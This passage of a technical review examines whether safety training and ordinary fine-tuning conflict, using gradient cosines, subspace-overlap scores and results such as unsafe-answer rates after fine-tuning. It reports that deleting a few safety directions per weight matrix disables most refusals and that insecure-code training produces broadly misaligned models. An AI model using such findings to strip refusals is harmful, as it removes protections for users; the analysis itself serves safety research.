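$$\frac{0.02\,(1-h) - 0.16\,h}{\sqrt{(1-h)^2 + h^2}}$$

This gives -0.03, -0.10 and -0.15 for the three mixtures, close to the measured values, so the intermediate measurements add little to the two at the ends. The same formula keeps the cosine positive until the harmful share reaches about 11%. Yet ordinary fine-tuning with a 5% harmful share produced a model that answered 34.9% of harmful requests unsafely, and a 10% share raised that to 51.0%. The formula is rough, but it illustrates how an average gradient can look safe while a minority of the examples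 makes the model unsafe. One possible reason is that the gradient of the sentiment task shrinks once the model has learned the task, and the harmful examples then dominate the average.

Zhang and colleagues also found strongly negative cosines on harmful data. They computed the cosine at successive training steps for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a supervised loss on refusals. They published the results only as a graph, so there is no exact value to compare with -0.16.

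Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write code with security holes can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, but not if the user in the training examples asks for the code for teaching purposes. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the gradients from the two kinds of example for one matrix in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the output projection of the last attention layer. The examples had identical answers and differed only in the user's request. Gradients from the same kind of example were often similar, while those from different kinds were often perpendicular or opposed.

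These cosines are not comparable with the others because Giordani first subtracted the average gradient from every example's gradient. This can make the cosine negative even when the original gradients don't conflict. For example, the gradients $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, -0.2)$ have a cosine of 0.92, but subtracting their average, $(1, 0)$, leaves $(0, 0.2)$ and $(0, -0.2)$, which have a cosine of -1. The result is good evidence that the model's gradients depend on the user's stated purpose, but not that a training step on one kind of example would raise the loss on the other.

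### Harmless data

With no harmful examples in the data, Yi and colleagues measured 0.02 and concluded that the two gradients did not conflict.

Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion using school mathematics problems and database queries. They describe the cosines as mostly negative, but also as oscillating around zero and frequently dropping below it. A cosine that swings evenly around zero is negative on only about half of the steps, and noise in small batches is enough to make it swing. To first order, the change in the safety loss depends on the sum of the inner products over all the steps, so positive steps cancel negative ones. Zhang and colleagues note that some steps had positive cosines, which would make the model safer. Without an average over the run, their graph is weak evidence of a net conflict.

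The same difficulty affects a measurement by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*. They fine-tuned a Llama model on SST2 and found a negative inner product in "a large fraction" of the steps. Their safety loss is also unusual, since it is the sum of three terms:

- the loss on a fixed refusal to a harmful request;
- the loss on the same refusal after they set to zero the neurons that best distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones;
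- the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without those neurons.

The model has never had to refuse without those neurons, so the second term probably starts high and may contribute much of the gradient. In that case the negative values would mostly reflect a conflict between labelling film reviews and learning a new kind of robustness. They would be less informative about whether labelling film reviews weakens the model's existing refusals.

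Wu and colleagues are the only group to report a large conflict on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and used the contrastive loss. The cosine was below -0.3 in many layers and stayed there over many passes through the data. By this measure, Alpaca's ordinary instructions conflict with safety about twice as strongly as Yi and colleagues' wholly harmful data. Yet the share of unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 30.9% to 33.1%.

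A single cosine for a dataset also averages over examples that may differ a lot. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked Alpaca examples by the cosine between each example's gradient and the gradient of openly harmful data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 with the lowest cosines (the low-conflict examples). The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples and 6.2% before any fine-tuning. With a different ranking method, training on the low-conflict examples raised the unsafe rate to 66.7%. In a version of the model trained with 10,000 extra safety examples, they led to more unsafe answers than random examples did (70.6% against 63.4%).

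Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much safety a model loses but isn't necessary for the loss. This is plausible, but the ranking is only relative, so the lowest-ranked examples may still have conflicted with safety. The training was also heavy enough that a hundred random examples lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, and damage on that scale may have little to do with safety in particular.

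### Preference optimisation

Two studies from 2026 measured gradient cosines between objectives for DPO. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) compared helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. None of these is harmlessness, so the cosines are not between safety and utility, but they are a useful reference for how closely related alignment objectives can be. For each objective, Kim and Lee computed the gradient on 128 pairs of answers at the starting weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To save memory, they included only the attention projections, the matrices that map information into and out of each attention layer.

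All six cosines were positive. They averaged 0.51 and ranged from 0.39 for helpfulness and instruction following to 0.61 for helpfulness and honesty. All the pairs came from one dataset, UltraFeedback, and part of the similarity may come from a general preference for better-written answers.

Kim and Lee also report that at least one of the four gradients had a different sign from the others on about 71% of the weights. This need not mean widespread conflict, because even gradients with pairwise cosines of 0.5 can differ in sign on many weights. Suppose the four gradients' entries at a given weight are $z_1 - z_0$, $z_2 - z_0$, $z_3 - z_0$ and $z_4 - z_0$, where the five $z$ values are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Any two of these entries have a correlation of 0.5. All four are positive only when $z_0$ is the smallest of the five values, and all four are negative only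 when it is the largest. Each case has a probability of 1/5, so the signs would disagree on 60% of the weights. Four unrelated gradients would disagree on 87.5%.

The measured 71% lies between these values, closer to 60%. The excess over 60% may come from weights whose gradients are nearly zero, where noise determines the sign.

Kim and Lee warn that these measurements are not evidence that improving one value must harm another. Because all six cosines are positive, a small step along the sum of the four gradients would improve all four objectives, at least in the weights they measured. Training one shared adapter instead of four separate ones lowered their average benchmark score from 49.0 to 46.0, but they decline to attribute the drop to gradient conflict.

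In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, using LoRA. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the gradient of the first objective on a fixed batch. The cosine between the two was close to zero in all the settings they studied, which included helpfulness and harmlessness from two different datasets.

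The model's preferences changed anyway. Bhandari and colleagues scored each objective by the share of answer pairs where training increased the model's preference for the better answer, so a score of 50% means no change from the original model.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Score on first objective after stage 1 (%) | After stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
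| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 |

Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF removed most of the earlier gain in helpfulness, but helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF left the earlier harmlessness intact. The gradients were nearly perpendicular in both cases. Bhandari and colleagues infer that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of the losses, though they call the evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA weights.

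Even cosines near zero can have a large effect when they add up over a long training run. Suppose the first objective's gradient has length 5, and training takes 1,000 steps, each moving the weights by 0.01 down the second objective's gradient. If the cosine between the two gradients is -0.02 at every step, the loss on the first objective rises by about $1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 5 \times 0.02 = 1$. To rule out direct opposition, a study would need to show that the cosines average to zero, not just that each one is small.

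Nobody seems to have published comparable cosines for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for answers it has generated itself.

### Why the results for harmless data disagree

The four measurements on harmless data differ in almost every respect. For Yi and colleagues the table gives their default set-up.

| Study | Model | Harmless data | Safety loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
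| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT | Sentiment labels | KL divergence from the aligned model | 0.02 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics, database queries | Refusal text | Around zero, often negative |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama | Sentiment labels | Refusal with and without key neurons, plus KL divergence | Negative in many steps |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2 | General instructions | Safe answers minus harmful answers | Below -0.3 in many layers |

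Yi and Zhang may not disagree. A cosine that oscillates around zero averages near zero, so 0.02 could be the average over many steps of a graph like Zhang and colleagues', or a single point on one. The difference between "no conflict" and "mild conflict" could therefore come from when in training the cosine was measured, though this is conjecture without the underlying values. Timing is a poor explanation for Wu and colleagues' result, because their cosine stayed below -0.3 over many epochs.

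The choice of safety loss is a better candidate explanation. Suppose the refusal and harmful-answer gradients are perpendicular and equal in length, and the utility gradient has a cosine of 0 with the first and 0.45 with the second. The contrastive cosine is then $-0.45/\sqrt{2}$, or about -0.32, while the refusal-text loss would show no conflict.

A cosine of 0.45 is plausible because the loss on harmful answers fell during Wu and colleagues' Alpaca training. The arithmetic and this one observation support the explanation, but the size of the effect is a guess until someone computes both cosines at the same weights.

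The KL loss can't explain in the same way why Yi and colleagues found no conflict. It tends to produce negative cosines early in training, so it should have made a conflict easier to find.

The utility data probably matters too. Alpaca answers can run to several sentences and look much more like compliance with a harmful request than SST2's single-label answers do. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on SST2 slightly lowered the share of unsafe answers, from 30.9% to 29.8%, while fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised it to 35.4%. These results measure behaviour rather than cosines, but they suggest that the sign of the cosine may depend on the task. The task can't be the whole explanation if the frequent conflicts Gao and colleagues found on SST2 are more than noise.

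Some of the difference may come from the weights each study covered. Wu and colleagues report a value for each layer, and the cosine for a whole model can be much closer to zero than the values for its layers. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures at a finer level, giving each attention head a conflict score of $(1 - \cos)/2$, so that 0.5 means perpendicular gradients. The choice of weights can change the cosine, but how much it contributed to the disagreement is unknown because none of the four results on harmless data includes both layer-by-layer and whole-model values.

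Yi and colleagues' use of LoRA is unlikely to have turned a cosine of -0.3 into one near zero, unless the adapter also covered different layers or changed the cosine later in training. At the start of training, LoRA's random matrix $A$ multiplies the gradients' inner product and squared lengths by the same constant on average, so the cosine has no strong tendency to shrink.

LoRA seems to reduce the damage that fine-tuning does to safety. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%, while it was 2.4% after LoRA training on 100 examples. But the runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, and LoRA may simply have changed the model less. The comparison doesn't measure the angle between the gradients.

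Noise could also make a real conflict look smaller, but Yi and colleagues' result on harmful data limits how much. They measured a cosine of -0.16, and no true cosine can be below -1, so noise can't have shrunk it to less than 0.16 times its true value. If the noise was similar on harmless data, a true cosine of -0.3 would have appeared as about -0.05 or lower, but they measured 0.02. Shrinkage alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. Random scatter of about 0.07 would close the remaining gap, and they give no margin of error that would rule it out.

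A fairly small experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. It would use one model and one harmless dataset, and compute the cosine for both the refusal-text loss and the contrastive loss at the same weights, layer by layer and for the whole model. As a control, it would also replace the harmful answers in the contrastive loss with long, harmless answers to other questions. If the cosine stayed near -0.3 with this control, the conflict would be between utility training and short refusals in general, and would have little to do with harm.

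## How is the overlap between two sets of weight updates measured?

A gradient cosine describes one training step at one setting of the weights. To compare whole stages of training, researchers measure how much the weight updates from those stages share the same main directions. The most explicit method is Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO), from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. It takes two updates to the same weight matrix and produces a number between 0 and 1.

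### From two models to two subspaces

Suppose one copy of a model has had safety training and another has had mathematics training. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a safety update $V$ and a utility update $W$ for every weight matrix.

Even subtracting the weights can introduce errors. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* loaded its models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a smaller change to a weight of that size is rounded either to zero or to a full 0.00012. These rounding errors probably add many weak, meaningless directions to an update.

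The next step is a singular value decomposition of each update. Its output directions are called left singular vectors, and its input directions are called right singular vectors. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, called its energy. Some researchers keep a fixed number $k$ of leading directions. MSO instead keeps the fewest directions that together reach a fixed share $\eta$ of the energy. That number can differ between the two updates, so each has its own, $k_V$ and $k_W$.

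Here is an example with three outputs and three inputs:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.41 & 0.35 \\ 0 & 1.41 & -0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values 3, 2 and 0.5, so their directions have energies of 9, 4 and 0.25. With $\eta = 0.9$, we keep two directions from each matrix, which hold 98% of its energy. We keep $e_1$ and $e_2$ from the safety update, where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the three output axes. We keep $e_1$ and $(e_2 + e_3)/\sqrt{2}$, which is halfway between the second and third axes, from the utility update.

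A LoRA update is a product $BA$, and *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that the factors $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ give the same product for any invertible matrix $R$. The cosine between the $B$ matrices of two runs can therefore be low even when the updates are the same. Multiplying $B$ by $R$ doesn't change the subspace that its columns span, so comparing these subspaces avoids the problem.

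This protection holds only if we keep all the columns of $B$. Suppose $B$ has columns $2e_1$ and $e_2$, so its leading direction is $e_1$. If we multiply the second column by 10 and divide the second row of $A$ by 10, the update $BA$ stays the same, but the leading direction of $B$ becomes $e_2$. If we want fewer directions than the LoRA rank, we should therefore decompose $BA$ rather than one factor.

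### Principal angles and the overlap score

The angles between two subspaces are called principal angles. There is one for each dimension of the smaller subspace, so two lines through the origin have just one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. To find each later angle, we repeat the search using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, worked out how to compute these angles accurately.

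In practice nobody has to search for these vectors. We put the kept directions of the safety update side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q_V$, do the same for the utility update to get $Q_W$, and multiply:

$$S = Q_V^\top Q_W$$

Each entry of $S$ is the cosine between one safety direction and one utility direction. As Björck and Golub showed, the singular values of $S$ are the cosines of the principal angles. In the example,

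$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the cosines are 1 and 0.71, and the angles are 0 and 45 degrees. The two subspaces share the axis $e_1$ exactly, and their remaining directions are halfway between parallel and perpendicular.

MSO is the average squared cosine over the principal angles:

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|S\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

Here $\|S\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $S$, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The example gives $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. The score is 0 when every safety direction is perpendicular to every utility direction, and 1 when the subspaces are identical or one contains the other.

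Hu and colleagues used the formula in 2021, before it had its name, to check whether LoRA runs with different ranks or random seeds learn the same directions. They set the number of directions by hand instead of using an energy threshold. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to safety in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, comparing 100 safety directions with 100 utility directions in each matrix of a Llama-2 chat model. They took these directions from the outputs that the model's existing weights produce on refusals and on ordinary answers, not from weight updates, so the score measures how the finished model uses its weights rather than what training changed. Zhang and colleagues apply the same formula to gradients.

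An average squared cosine discards some of the information in the angles. A score of 0.5 can mean that half of the directions coincide and the other half are perpendicular, or that all of them are 45 degrees apart. Removing the shared directions while leaving the others alone is possible only in the first case. The individual angles are therefore worth reporting too, and they take almost no extra computation.

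Other papers summarize the same angles differently. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, relates forgetting to the smallest angle alone. In the example that angle is zero, so by this measure the two subspaces are as close as identical ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which gives 0.85 instead of 0.75. The relative difference can be much larger for unrelated subspaces, where a mean squared cosine of 0.004 can correspond to a mean cosine as high as 0.063. We therefore can't compare overlaps from different papers without knowing how each was calculated.

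MSO also gives one score per matrix, and a language model has hundreds of matrices, so getting a single number for the whole model requires averaging the scores or choosing layers. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* shows layers about 70% and 85% of the way through the network in its main comparison and the other layers in an appendix.

### How much overlap arises by chance?

Two unrelated subspaces are not perpendicular on average, and the larger they are, the more they overlap. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions they sit in, which for output directions is the number of rows in the weight matrix. Take one direction of length 1 from the utility subspace, and let the safety subspace be a random one with $k_V$ dimensions. No part of the space is special, so the random subspace captures on average a fraction $k_V/d$ of the direction's squared length. Adding this up over all $k_W$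 utility directions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|_F^2 = \frac{k_V k_W}{d}$$

Dividing by the smaller of $k_V$ and $k_W$ leaves the larger one on top:

$$\text{chance baseline} = \frac{\max(k_V, k_W)}{d}$$

In the three-dimensional example, the baseline is 2/3, so the score of 0.75 is only slightly above chance. The score cannot be below 0.5 in this example, because two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line.

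Real weight matrices have far more dimensions. If $d = 4096$, $k_V = 100$ and $k_W = 400$, the baseline is $400/4096$, or about 0.10. If we kept 100 directions from each update, it would be about 0.024. A measured overlap of 0.10 is therefore about what chance would produce in the first case and about four times that in the second.

MSO is especially prone to this confusion because the energy threshold sets $k_V$ and $k_W$. An update whose energy is spread over many directions has a high baseline against everything. Suppose safety and mathematics have an overlap of 0.30 with a baseline of 0.25, while safety and code have an overlap of 0.20 with a baseline of 0.05. The first raw score is higher, but the second pair shares much more than chance would explain. One simple adjustment is to divide the excess over the baseline by the largest excess possible:

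$$\frac{\text{MSO} - b}{1 - b}$$

where $b$ is the baseline. This gives 0.07 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second.

The measured overlap can also exceed the random baseline very easily. For random subspaces with 100 and 400 dimensions out of 4,096, the standard deviation of the overlap is only about 0.0006, so a measured value of 0.11 would be nearly 20 standard deviations above chance. This would rule out random subspaces, which were not expected in the first place. Two updates, like two gradients from the same model, may share directions for reasons unrelated to safety.

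*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that a random baseline can be misleading. It measured the overlap between four-dimensional subspaces for a model's persona in four domains (medicine, code, finance and sports). The average overlap between domains was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of 0.00078, but still lower than the 0.801 average for style subspaces, which served as a control. Topic subspaces, another control, averaged 0.455.

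As with the cosine, pairs of unrelated utility tasks would give a better lower reference. There should also be an upper reference, which can come from two runs of the same safety training with different random seeds. These runs will not overlap completely, and if their overlap is only 0.4, an overlap of 0.3 between safety and mathematics is large.

### Taking the size of each direction into account

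MSO uses the singular values only to select which directions to keep, so the first direction of an update counts as much as the hundredth, even if it holds a thousand times as much energy.

*LoRA-X* (2025), a paper on moving LoRA adapters between image-generation models, gives a weighted alternative:

$$\frac{\|V^\top W\|_F^2}{\|V^\top V\|_F\,\|W^\top W\|_F}$$

In the example, this gives 0.93 instead of 0.75 because the direction both updates share exactly is also the largest in each. However, the paper notes that an adapter can amplify features with very small singular values, and its formula gives those features almost no weight.

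The energy-kept ratio, from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, uses the singular values of one update only. It projects the whole utility update onto the leading $k$ safety directions and reports the share of energy that survives:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(W) = \frac{\|Q_V Q_V^\top W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

In the example, projecting $W$ onto $e_1$ and $e_2$ deletes its third row. The remaining rows have energy $9 + 2 + 0.125 = 11.125$ out of 13.25, a ratio of 0.84. By the same argument as before, a random subspace keeps $k/d$ of the energy on average, so the ratio expected by chance is again 0.67. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to argue that projecting a few safety directions out of a utility gradient removes little of the gradient, assuming it is unrelated to those directions.

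The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update would survive a projection, which is more useful in practice than what MSO measures. The two can give very different values. Suppose a utility update has 99% of its energy in one direction that lies inside the safety subspace, and the rest in 99 small directions outside it. With 100 directions kept on each side, MSO is 0.01, but the energy-kept ratio is 0.99. The reverse can happen if the utility update has many small directions inside the safety subspace and one large direction outside it. Unlike MSO, the ratio also depends on which update we project onto which.

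A third measure, the cumulative explained ratio, describes a single matrix. Zhang and colleagues define it for a gradient with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$ as

$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$$

This ratio shows how concentrated a gradient is. If it reaches 0.9 at $k = 10$, the leading ten directions hold 90% of the energy. MSO keeps directions until the ratio reaches its threshold $\eta$. Some concentration is normal even without any structure. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random noise, the leading 100 directions are 2.4% of the total but hold about 9% of the energy.

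The cumulative explained ratio cannot show whether two gradients share any directions, because a safety gradient with only ten important directions could lie entirely inside or entirely outside the utility subspace.

The table gives all the measures for the example, keeping the same number of directions from each update:

| Directions kept | MSO | Energy-kept ratio | Chance baseline for both | Cumulative explained ratio |
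|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the energy-based measures assume that the largest directions are the important ones, which is not guaranteed. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) constructs data in which the leading components keep more than 99.9999% of the variance but lose all information about a rare class of events. The result is about data, but the reasoning also applies to weight updates. If refusals depended on a small part of an update, a subspace with 99% of the energy could miss it.

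### What the overlap score ignores

The most serious omission is the sign. MSO squares the cosines, so an update and its exact reversal score 1. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* compares fine-tuning updates with the negated alignment update, on the grounds that undoing alignment is a kind of harmful training, but the alignment update itself would give the same overlap. A high score can therefore mean that mathematics training repeats what safety training did, undoes it, or uses the same directions for something else. An ordinary cosine, which takes one line of code, would help to separate the first two cases.

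An MSO of 1 also doesn't distinguish two identical subspaces from a small one contained in a larger one. If all 100 safety directions lie inside a utility subspace with 400 dimensions, MSO is 1, even though the other 300 utility dimensions are orthogonal to the safety subspace. Dividing $\|S\|_F^2$ by $k_V$ gives the fraction of the safety subspace inside the utility subspace, here 1. Dividing it by $k_W$ gives the fraction of the utility subspace inside the safety subspace, here 0.25. MSO is always the larger of these two fractions. In this example, utility training could disturb every safety direction, even though most utility directions don't overlap with the safety subspace.

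MSO also depends on how many directions we keep. In the table, it falls from 1 to 0.75 and then returns to 1 for the same two updates. It is always 1 when we keep all $d$ directions from either update, because that subspace then contains the other one. Real updates probably show a similar pattern, partly because of noise. *QuanTA* (2024) argues that the trailing directions of a fine-tuning update come largely from random parameter changes that don't affect the task. In that case, two updates have similar leading directions, and their overlap drops as we include the noisier ones.

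How quickly the overlap drops depends on the task. *QuanTA* compared LoRA runs of ranks 64 and 128 and found that they shared only the first few directions on RTE, a small test of logical inference between sentences, but many more on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions. A single value of $k$ could therefore include mostly signal for one task and mostly noise for another. A curve over many values of $k$ or $\eta$, plotted with the baseline, is much more informative than one score.

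The cut-off can also be unstable. If the 100th and 101st singular values are nearly equal, a slight change in the training data can make the 101st direction replace the 100th. Replacing one direction out of 100 hardly matters, but if many singular values near the cut-off are almost equal, many directions can change at once. Repeating the calculation with another seed would show whether this happens.

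Every update has two principal subspaces, one of output directions and one of input directions, and the overlap can be high in one and low in the other. If two single-direction updates write to the same output direction but respond to perpendicular inputs, their overlap is 1 on the output side and 0 on the input side. Their inner product is also 0, because for single-direction matrices it equals the output similarity times the input similarity. So a complete overlap on one side doesn't show that two kinds of training interfere. *AlphaToken* (2026) uses the same product formula to compare the gradients of individual tokens without storing them in full.

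Papers differ on whether they compare input or output directions, and they don't always make the choice clear. Hu and colleagues used the input side. Zhang and colleagues used left singular vectors, and so does the formula for MSO, although the text of *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* refers to right singular vectors when it defines its safety subspace. Left singular vectors correspond to outputs if the code multiplies a weight matrix by a column of inputs, but to inputs if it multiplies a row of inputs by the matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, the choice of side changes the baseline for 400 directions from 0.098 to 0.028.

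### Why short refusals give low-rank gradients

Researchers sometimes compute these measures on gradients instead of updates, and then the length of the text imposes a limit of its own. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. For each token $t$, let $h_t$ be the layer's input and $\delta_t$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient of the loss for the whole text is

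$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t h_t^\top$$

Each term has one output direction and one input direction, so its rank is 1. A sum of $T$ such terms has rank at most $T$. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, prove this for a single sequence of tokens and add that the rank is lower when some of the $h_t$ or $\delta_t$ are linear combinations of the others. *DAGER* (2024) gives the same limit for a batch, where $T$ is the total number of tokens across all examples.

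$T$ has to include both the prompt and the answer. The loss usually covers only the answer, but the answer's tokens attend to the prompt, so the prompt's tokens also contribute to the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues print the one safety example used in their method, a six-word request followed by a two-sentence refusal. It is about 20 tokens long, plus any chat template markers, so its gradient in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can't have a rank above a few dozen. The gradient from a mathematics problem with a 200-token worked solution can have a rank above 200. The safety gradient would therefore look more concentrated than the mathematics gradient even if safety had no special geometry. The same limit on rank would apply to a short reply that has nothing to do with safety, such as "Sorry, I can't open that file".

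The limit matters little for larger batches, since 64 examples of 40 tokens allow a rank of 2,560. Zhang and colleagues report that safety gradients are more concentrated than mathematics or code gradients, and the token limit alone can't explain this. For Llama, their cumulative explained ratio for safety was only 0.98 at $k = 1000$, so at least some of the gradients had a rank above 1,000.

Repetition is a more plausible explanation for the low rank of batch gradients. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, and tokens in similar positions probably have similar $h_t$ and $\delta_t$, so their terms reinforce the same few directions. The control proposed for the cosine, which uses short fixed replies to harmless requests, would also test this if it had the same total number of tokens as the refusals. If the gradients from the two sets were equally concentrated, the low rank would be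 a property of short, formulaic text rather than of safety.

The token limit applies to one gradient, not to a whole update. An update adds up many steps, each with its own examples, so its rank can grow with every step. Adam can raise the rank even within a single step, because it rescales each entry separately. For example, the gradient

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 1, since its second row is twice its first. If Adam halves the bottom-right entry relative to the others, the matrix becomes

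$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 2. Short answers are therefore a much weaker explanation for a low-rank update after full fine-tuning than for a low-rank gradient.

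## Do safety training and ordinary fine-tuning change separate subspaces?

If safety training and ordinary fine-tuning changed separate parts of a model's weights, a developer could protect one part and train the rest freely. Some methods for keeping models safe depend on a version of this idea. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, splits a model's weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant components before fine-tuning. Published measurements seem to conflict on whether such a split exists.

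### The case for a small, separate subspace

Wei and colleagues made an early version of the case in 2024, using the safety and utility directions that they took from the outputs of a Llama-2 chat model. From each weight matrix $W$, they deleted the part that lies in the safety directions but outside the utility directions:

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi_u)\,\Pi_s W$$

Here $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_u$ project onto the safety and utility directions. In one run on the 7-billion-parameter model, they deleted six safety directions per matrix and protected 96 utility directions. The model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests, up from 0%, but its average accuracy on six tests with fixed answer options stayed at 0.58. Across their experiments, deleting fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix (about 2.5%) was enough to disable most refusals. They counted any answer without a standard refusal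 phrase as a failure to refuse, which would include garbled text, but the steady accuracy makes a general breakdown unlikely.

The more recent evidence from Zhang and colleagues comes from gradients. They computed the cumulative explained ratio, the share of a gradient's energy in its leading directions, for refusals, school mathematics and database queries:

| Model | Leading directions | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
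|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| | 100 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| | 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| | 100 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The safety gradient is clearly the most concentrated in all three models, but the utility gradients are concentrated too. A hundred directions hold at least 70% of their energy, compared with about 9% for random noise in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Zhang and colleagues describe the utility gradients as high-dimensional, which is true only relative to the safety gradient.

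A gradient can be concentrated in a few directions without being separate from other gradients, but these figures limit how much the two can overlap. In Llama, the mathematics gradient's ten leading output directions hold 45% of its energy, and no other ten can hold more. The ten leading safety directions could therefore hold anywhere from 0 to 45% of that energy, compared with about 0.2% for ten random directions. Zhang and colleagues do not report a measurement of the overlap between the safety and utility subspaces, which would have narrowed the range.

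They also don't control for the length or repetitiveness of the refusals. The code data happens to provide a partial check on length. Its answers are single database queries, often about as short as a refusal, yet the code gradient is the least concentrated of the three in Llama and Mistral. So short answers alone probably don't explain the concentration, although the code prompts are longer because they include a description of the database. Repetitive wording could still explain it, since database queries vary much more than refusals do.

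Zhang and colleagues claim that one refusal can locate the safety subspace. Their evidence comes from Llama, where the overlap between the single-example and batch subspaces was above 0.8 in every layer they plotted. How far this is above chance depends on how many directions they compared, which they don't specify. If they took ten directions from each gradient, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.002. But if they kept every direction with a nonzero singular value, and the batch held, say, 64 examples of 40 tokens, the batch subspace could have up to 2,560 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the overlap expected by chance could be as high as 0.63. It is more likely that they compared only a few directions, since they call them "principal".

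Even on that reading, the paper lacks a necessary comparison with the overlap between one mathematics problem and the refusal batch. If that overlap were also 0.8, the shared directions would be a feature of the model, unrelated to refusing.

### Is the subspace isolated from general ability?

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, make the stronger claim that a low-rank safety subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from the model's general capabilities. To find it, they run 128 harmful requests and their refusals through the aligned model, record the outputs of each weight matrix, and keep the leading directions. They then project a safety update onto those directions and add only the projected part to the model they want to make safer.

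Their best evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). They compared four versions of the model, including one that used DARE, an existing method that deletes random entries of an update and scales up the rest.

| Version | Refusals on AdvBench (%) | BBH, reasoning | GSM8K, mathematics | IFEval, following instructions |
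|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 87 | 68.3 | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| With the whole safety update | 98 | 20.0 | 81.0 | 35.0 |
| With the DARE version of the update | 98 | 20.0 | 81.0 | 45.9 |
| With the projected update | 98 | 68.5 | 84.5 | 81.9 |

The projection kept the whole gain in refusals and removed the alignment tax. Repeating the experiment with LoRA gave similar results. These results are good evidence that the safety gain and most of the damage came from different parts of the update.

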